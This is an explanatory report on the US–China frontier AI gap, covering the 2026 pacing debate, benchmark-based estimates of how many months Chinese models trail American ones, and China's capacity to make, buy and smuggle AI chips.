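# Whether China and Other States Can Match or Constrain Frontier AI Developed Elsewhere

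## The question and the background it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. American companies build the strongest ones, and Chinese companies lag behind. In early December 2026, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, put the lag at six to seven months. This raises two questions. If one country or company builds a very capable AI system, how soon will others have something similar? And can that developer change what the others do by withholding its work or slowing it down?

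### The dispute

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry, that is, to deliberately slow the development of frontier models. Hajdari noted in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive supported the employees' call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should, without halting training, take longer to make their models safe and have outside evaluators check the work.

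The next day a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. Qi's article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), reported his remark along with Chinese experts' view that the dispute was superficial because both American camps wanted to contain China.

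The argument behind Trump's answer is older than today's models. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, gives its usual wording: if we don't build extremely capable AI, China will. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and describes American technology companies using it soon afterwards to fend off regulation. The companies therefore have a motive for repeating the argument, though that doesn't make it false.

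The opposing view is that China keeps up largely because America goes first. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares America to a speedboat and China to the water-skier behind it. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) uses his comparison to argue that if America slows down, China will too, because Chinese developers have much less computing power and make up for it partly by training on the output of American models.

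Amodei's position is somewhere between the two. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down, since a longer delay would let Chinese projects move ahead. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was asking for legislation to slow frontier AI development. He still called an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

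### Four claims inside one slogan

"If we stop, China will build it anyway" runs together several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Others will match the capability at some date.
2. They will match it soon enough to matter.
3. Withholding by one developer changes that date.
4. A state can stop or slow a developer abroad.

Hardly anyone disputes that other states will eventually match frontier AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that competitors "can and will replicate" advanced AI, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. But this prediction settles very little, because it would be true whether a rival caught up in one year or fifteen.

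Whether followers catch up soon enough to matter depends on the capability gap, which is the number of months between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model reaching it. It also depends on what the leader wants to do with that time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, alarmed the White House with its skill at cyberattacks. In June, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted that China would have an equal model before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A few months might be enough for software companies to fix the flaws such a model finds, but would not be enough to negotiate a treaty. China may see the gap differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes to China a plan that treats a gap of one or two years as manageable and a gap of four or five as a disaster.

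Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect AI systems to start building better AI systems, allowing whoever is ahead at that moment to pull away for good. They therefore think even a short lead could be decisive. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, rejects this view in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, published as Lindsay's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He argues that new knowledge requires experiments in the world, which take time however clever the system is.

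Trump and Sheehan's real disagreement is over the claim about withholding, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose an American company would reach some level of ability in January and a Chinese company would reach it seven months later, in August. The American company then delays by six months, to July. If the Chinese company works entirely from its own resources, it still arrives in August, and the gap shrinks to one month. If it depends entirely on what the American company releases, it arrives the following February, and the gap stays at seven months. Trump's answer assumes an outcome near August, while Sheehan's water-skier analogy assumes one near February. The actual date could fall anywhere between the two.

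Withholding also covers two kinds of conduct, controlled release and pacing. In a controlled release, a developer gives a finished model only to selected users, or delays its release, because of what the model can do. The developer can still use the model itself, including for research on the next one. A developer that paces itself builds more slowly, so nobody has the model until later. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies frightened by their unreleased models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That advice is reasonable for a company that only wants to avoid doing harm itself, but a company that wants the whole world to reach a dangerous capability later can achieve this alone only if its slowdown also delays its rivals.

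The final part of the question is whether states can constrain developers beyond their borders. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Asia Society paper doubts that denying chips can preserve a lead at all. Most of this debate concerns American action against Chinese companies, but the same question applies to China, the European Union or anyone else that wants to restrain a developer in California. Agreements between governments are a separate question because the other side consents to them.

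The slogan is true only if others will match the capability soon and withholding it would not change when they do. It requires no claim about export controls. So a person can, without contradiction, accept that China will catch up, think that an American slowdown would delay that, and doubt that chip controls work.

### How a frontier model is made

A model of this kind is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. These numbers start out random.

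Developers first gather data such as web pages, books, computer code and images. Training software then feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction of the next fragment of text with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. By predicting trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, a great many facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Engineers call this stage pretraining, and it can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

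A pretrained network can continue text but does not yet reliably answer questions or carry out work. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a fault in a program. An automatic check scores each attempt, for instance by testing whether the program now works, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The task and its check together are called an "environment". One way developers behind the frontier save money is by buying environments later. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest ones, and ChinaTalk notes that sellers often offer them more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

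Every stage uses compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls it the most important ingredient of frontier models, though Anthropic also campaigns to keep chips from its Chinese competitors. Graylin puts less weight on it. He told Lindsay that ten times the compute might halve a model's error rate, while a single change to an algorithm can bring a gain of five or ten times. If his rough figure held at every scale, a developer with half its rival's compute would make only about 23 per cent more errors, so a chip shortage would hurt a follower much less than the gap in compute suggests. But finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need compute. A company short of chips may also train a good model and then struggle to run it for millions of customers.

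### What users get

A trained model is a file of weights, and what other people can do with it depends on whether they have the file.

Most leading American models are closed. Customers reach them through an app or through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, as Chan explained to a committee of Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). The model runs on machines that the company owns or rents, and the customer receives only its output. The company can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can also exclude whole countries. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners based in China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies are located. But the company cannot take back output it has already sent, and a competitor can train its own model on that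 output, a practice called distillation.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many of the top Chinese models are open-weight. People who download a model can run it on private machines, adapt it, and train away its safeguards. The developer cannot see them do this or take back the copies. Graylin counts about 200,000 modified versions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

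Open weights still have limits. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 800 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary disk, but running the model at a useful speed takes several expensive chips. The weights also leave out most of what is needed to reproduce the model, since developers usually keep their training data, environments and records of failed experiments private. For a country with no frontier laboratory, though, being able to use a model may be enough, and when somebody publishes comparable weights may matter more than anything the country's own engineers do.

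### The companies

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google makes Gemini and designs many of the chips Gemini runs on.

On the Chinese side, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. The start-up Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider, is by far the largest of the four.

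The supply chain for the chips has few alternatives at each step. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the AI chips that most developers want and has TSMC make them. Huawei designs the leading Chinese alternative. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, cannot buy ASML's best machines and, as Chan describes, has to make advanced chips with older equipment, at higher cost and with more defective chips. An American frontier model usually depends on a Dutch machine and a Taiwanese factory, so governments besides Washington and Beijing can also block part of the supply.

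Several of these companies have a financial interest in the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from weaker Chinese competition. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the risks of AI overblown, according to The Straits Times. Huawei faces less competition at home because American controls keep Nvidia's best products out of China.

### What each kind of evidence can show

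Benchmark comparisons are the most direct measure of the capability gap. They record when a follower's model reached a score that a leader's model had reached earlier. They miss models that developers haven't released, which could bias the result either way. ChinaTalk argues that dating models by public release understates the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, warns in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China may also have very good private models. A high score can also mislead. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compares distilled models to pupils taught to pass tests in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

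Chip counts give a rough upper limit on how much training a country's developers could do. They are weak evidence of how well the developers use their chips, and smuggled or rented chips are hard to count.

Studies of export controls compare chip sales, prices and models before and after a rule took effect. The whole industry was changing at the same time, so a difference between the two periods may not be due to the rule. A study that covers only the first year could also miss later effects. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI at first but may speed up China's own chip industry over the longer run.

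The main evidence of copying comes from American companies' own logs. Companies can use them to tell that somebody harvested a model's answers, and how many, but finding out how much the harvester's model improved takes training experiments or estimates. The companies also have a stake in the accusation, and Beijing rejects it as baseless, DW reports.

Case histories of restricted releases show how long after a developer held something back someone else offered something comparable. They can't show when a rival would have done so if the developer had released immediately, and there are few cases to compare.

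Official texts are evidence of what a government wants its officials to do or foreigners to believe. Spending, licensing and enforcement are better evidence of its priorities, because they require it to give something up.

Formal models of races between developers show what follows from assumptions about rewards, risks and what each side knows. They can show which assumption underlies a disagreement, but not whether that assumption is true.

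Estimates of what a slowdown would do rest on the least evidence, because the US government has not yet slowed its AI developers as a matter of policy. Researchers have to combine an estimate of the gap between US and Chinese AI with an estimate of how much China gains by following, and an error in either affects the result.

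## How far Chinese models trail American ones on benchmarks

In June 2026 Axios compared two estimates of the American lead. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it, while David Sacks put it at six to nine months. Both estimates could be right. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the size of the gap depends on which benchmarks an analyst picks and how they convert the scores into a lead.

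### From scores to months

Analysts can measure the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given date and finding when the best American model had the same score. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and calculating it requires only existing results. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers take to match a given American model, which analysts have to forecast for the newest models. Most published figures are backward-looking, but a government that wants to know how long it has before a Chinese company offers something like Claude Mythos needs the forward-looking gap.

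The research institute Epoch AI publishes the best-known series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how steeply results on it rise with ability, then gives each model the score that best fits all its results. A model can therefore get a score without results on every benchmark. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

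Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, five months behind the best American models by Epoch AI's measure. Epoch counts back to the last day on which the best American model had the same score or a lower one, and treats scores within one point of each other as the same. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 in Epoch's table. The best American models scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5.

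That is close to the shortest gap these numbers can give, because scores rise in jumps. GPT-5 scored 150 on 7 August 2025. Chinese models passed it on 20 April 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the same day that China overtook GPT-5 after more than eight months. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines. This evens out the jumps, but it would also hide a real change of pace for a while.

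A forward-looking estimate also requires an assumption about how fast Chinese models will improve. scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, would score about 161 on Epoch's index, and that Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July, would score about 155.5. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, closing the 5.5-point gap would take almost five months, in addition to the three months between the April announcement and the July launch. scaling01's trend line for Moonshot's models reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview. Its trend line for the leading Chinese models together reaches that score in March 2027, after 11 months. Looking backward, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

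These are one blogger's estimates, and their margins of error are large. Anthropic had scored Mythos Preview only on its own version of the index, and the converted score has a 90 per cent range of 158 to 166, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual speed. The forecast also assumes that Chinese developers keep up their recent pace, which depends partly on American chips and models, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*.

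### Epoch's series

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The average uses data through December 2025.

Epoch AI's closest equivalent to an update compares open-weight models from any country with closed models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. In an earlier edition, the gap was three months and about seven points. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this comparison comes close to measuring how far Chinese models trail.

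A four-month lag seems inconsistent with an eight-point gap, since at 14 points a year eight points should take about seven months. The likely reason, as with Kimi K2.6, is that Epoch's rule starts counting just before an American jump, while the gap in points includes the whole jump. Estimates of four and seven months may therefore describe the same results.

Small score revisions can also change the measured gap, even when the models stay the same. In the edition with data to December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, about two points below OpenAI's o3, so its lag was measured from o3's release in April 2025, seven and a half months before its own. In the later edition, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5 and o3 scores 147.3, which counts as equal. The lag is now shorter because it is measured from the release of whichever later American model pulled ahead.

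The latest estimates put Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from the end of November 2026, cites an Epoch finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published on 1 December by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk gave an estimate of six to seven months the same week. These estimates probably draw on much the same benchmark results, so their agreement provides less confirmation than it appears to.

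### What the government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the rules on chip exports, so it is not a neutral party. However, it publishes its method and committed to a list of benchmarks in advance.

The method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

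1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures, then rescales the abilities so that 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. For example, a 400-point gain would raise a model's chance of success on a task from 50 per cent (odds of 1 to 1) to 91 per cent (10 to 1).

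In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model at 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek solves a task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6 per cent of the time, a gap of less than five points. This is why models with different abilities get similar scores on a test that has become easy for all of them.

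CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5 and was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its skill at cyberattacks similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed by six months overall and four in cyberattacks. Z.ai had rated the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have put it no more than two months behind. But on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

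The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar lag in cyber using different tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 hacking tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 trailed by just under seven months. UK AISI's overall estimate is four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025.

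That is the best evidence that the gap narrowed, but it covers only one skill and one period. The American models that GLM-5.2 matched came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability UK AISI had seen. The institute warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. They could take much longer to match the newer models than the four months GLM-5.2 took to match the earlier ones.

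UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into an attack and earns marks for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which cites the institutes' chart. The American models reached the last stage, running any code the attacker likes on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it for none.

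The institutes didn't express this gap in months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from this one benchmark. However, Kimi K3 also fell well short in the simulated network attack.

The institutes switched off the American companies' filters in these tests to measure the most the models can do. The public gets the filtered versions, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. The practical gap for a would-be attacker is therefore smaller than the gap in ability.

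### Readings that put the gap near zero

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people kept describing China as catching up during a year when evaluations consistently showed it was behind. Much of the support for that description came from two percentages.

Stanford's comes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only differences carry information. A lead of d points means that the leader should win a share of votes equal to

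1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For 39 points that is 56 per cent. Voters preferred the American model slightly more often than not.

The 2.7 per cent lead is 39 points divided by a score of about 1,450, and it is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the lead would become 8.7 per cent, even though no votes had changed. The gap has narrowed, though. In May 2023 GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points, which corresponds to winning at least 85 per cent of the time.

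Chinese models have narrowed the gap in voters' preferences. On Arena's separate leaderboard for web pages, GLM-5.2 ranked second, ahead of GPT-5.5 and every version of Claude Opus 4, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. CAISI had rated the same model on a par with GPT-5.2. Both results can be right, because voters can easily see which of two pages looks better but will seldom notice which model could do harder engineering work.

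The other percentage comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that it put the American lead at 3 per cent in October, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, describes the figure as the lowest on record. The underlying scores on the LiveBench benchmark were 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

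The percentage gap is more meaningful on LiveBench than on Arena because LiveBench scores have a more natural zero, but it looks small because both models score near the top of the scale. DeepSeek lost 18.9 marks and the other model lost 16.6, so DeepSeek lost 14 per cent more. The comparison also covers only the best Chinese model, which ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Calculating the gap in months would require the date when an American model first scored 81.1, which Bloomberg Intelligence's figures don't include.

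Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop, and most of them produced a fully working site, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. For someone who needs a site like this, there is no gap in performance and the Chinese model is the better buy. But the task was too easy to separate most of the models, so the result is very weak evidence about which country's models can do something new.

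CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show how far the choice of test can move the answer:

| Benchmark | Task | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | Yes | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real programs | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 |
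| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into attacks | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a tool in another programming language | No | 41.7 | 80.1 |

The mathematics test has 30 problems, so GLM-5.2 missed less than half a problem per sitting on average, and even a model twice as able could hardly have scored higher. On PortBench, which measures the share of hidden checks that a rewritten tool passes, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. An analyst could honestly report either result, but only PortBench leaves enough room above GLM-5.2's score to show a difference between the models.

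This pattern is older than GLM-5.2. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 89.3 to GPT-5's 89.8 on a broad knowledge test, but 40.0 to GPT-5's 73.5 on one of the hacking tests.

### Practice on the test

PortBench differs from the mathematics test in secrecy as well as difficulty. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data (contamination), and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also buy or write practice material that resembles a benchmark without copying it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from August 2026, describes this as standard at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy data for the benchmarks where they trail. American developers also use such material, so it shrinks the measured gap only if Chinese developers use it more or gain more from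 it.

CAISI's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with that suspicion. DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA Diamond. On the two tests that CAISI considers uncontaminated, it scored 44 to Opus's 60 on PortBench and 46 to 63 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But a model that is narrower than its rivals could produce the same pattern without memorising answers, and Interconnects says GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the best American models. The secrecy of test questions can't fully explain the gaps either, since ExploitBench is public and the gap there is nearly as wide as on PortBench. The Decoder suggests that distillation left holes in what Kimi K3 learned.

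Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which test results to publish. Moonshot released results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (carrying out tasks over many steps), while none tested cyber skills or seriously tested mathematics. When Epoch ran FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). Results that a developer selects and measures itself deserve less weight than results from UK AISI or CAISI.

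Outside testers can underestimate a model. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without the prompt wording that Z.ai recommends.

### Release dates and finished models

Every gap so far is measured between public dates. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed it on Epoch's scores at the time. China was therefore at least eight months behind o3 counting from the release, or at least twelve counting from the announcement, although the version OpenAI showed in December may have differed slightly from the one it released in April.

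The delay was shorter for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's employees could use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Measuring from that date would lengthen scaling01's forward-looking gap from 8.6 months to about ten.

Only the difference between the two countries' release delays affects the measured gap. If American companies hold a finished model for three months and Chinese companies for one, public dates understate the gap by two months. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America adds about a month. But Chinese developers now wait as well. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August article from DeepLearning.AI. ChinaTalk is probably right that public dates understate the American lead, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

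### The standing at the end of November 2026

The company Artificial Analysis publishes an index that averages models' results on tests of economically useful tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100. In June, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the American model Opus 4.8 scored 56. In August, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5. By the end of November, Tom's Hardware reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

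The gap grew from three points to 18 in three months, but Artificial Analysis changed its scoring method in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than Kimi K3 had in August. Moonshot is unlikely to have made its newer model that much worse, so most of the drop must come from the new scale. Chinese models did poorly on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware also attributes part of the wider gap to real progress by American companies. Separating the two effects would require scoring the new models under the old method.

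The index had also been misleading in the other direction. In July, scaling01 used it to estimate that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier, and that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 if the trends held. But scaling01 distrusted that result because coding and agentic tasks make up more than half of the index, and preferred the five-month estimate from Epoch's index.

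Tom's Hardware forecasts that tighter chip rules and defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla estimated for open-weight models in September. Estimates of the gap in months from the same weeks range from six to seven. That is longer than the four months Epoch measured for open-weight models in the first half of the year and about equal to Epoch's average for China since 2023.

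## How much computing power China can make, buy, rent and smuggle

Chinese developers stay within six or seven months of American ones with far less compute. Estimates of China's compute range from about a seventh to about a hundredth of America's, mostly because some count the chips each country's companies make, others count the chips each country can use, and others count only what the leading laboratories can use.

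### Making the chips

A chip factory builds circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by projecting patterns of light onto it layer by layer. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the American and Dutch governments have kept out of China since 2019, can print the finest patterns in one exposure. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which need several exposures for the same patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

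Even these older machines come from abroad. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call them the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips and complain that the rules still let some Chinese buyers have them. They wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls.

Even SMIC's working chips perform worse than TSMC's, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to the group's scenario of an AI race up to 2028. Huawei has also used TSMC wafers obtained despite the American ban, so its past sales are a poor measure of what SMIC can make alone.

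Huawei's Ascend chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Published specifications support the higher figure. Tom's Hardware lists 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion calculations a second) for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and 35 for Nvidia's Rubin. Rubin also reads its memory about five times as fast. Memory speed matters most when a company runs a model for customers, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly to generate each answer.

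Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, but the AI Futures Project notes that it needs about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance. That estimate is for a system built with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory, and one built with Chinese components could need even more.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, may be the tightest limit for now. The United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of the AI chips Huawei makes this year contain Chinese memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. If stockpiles ran out and smuggling stopped before Chinese memory production grew, Huawei would have to use slower memory or cut its output by up to five-sixths.

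IFP expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. It puts American production at 6.89 million, which must include the chips that TSMC makes for American companies. American output would then be 43 to 111 times Huawei's, which Fist and colleagues round to 50 to 100 times.

An earlier Institute for Progress estimate, also for 2026, put the American advantage at only 21 to 49 times. Much of that range came from whether four-bit or eight-bit calculations were counted. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, calculate faster with four-bit numbers, so counting four-bit calculations makes the American advantage look larger. Which measure is fairer depends on how much of the work a developer can do at the lower precision.

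Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if it made many more chips than public estimates suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and Nvidia is selling more of them.

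### Buying, renting and smuggling

Most of China's compute therefore comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of it at the end of 2027. Fist and colleagues say the United States makes 50 to 100 times as much compute as China but has access to only ten times as much. Their figures imply a larger American share. If Americans used everything they made, Chinese factories would supply only 10 to 20 per cent of what China uses. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, since 80,000 Hours may include older Huawei chips with TSMC wafers, while Fist and colleagues compare current production.

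China could buy far more chips legally than it does. In January the Trump administration allowed Chinese customers to buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as Americans buy, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calculated that this quota was more than double the number of chips Chinese manufacturers would make in 2026, TIME reports. The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, according to AI Frontiers. If all the Chinese-made chips were 910Cs, the full quota would add more than two and a half times as much processing power as China's own output.

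But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards are meant for gaming and design, and fall just under the export limits. They are weaker than data-centre chips, so the count is a poor measure of how much compute they add.

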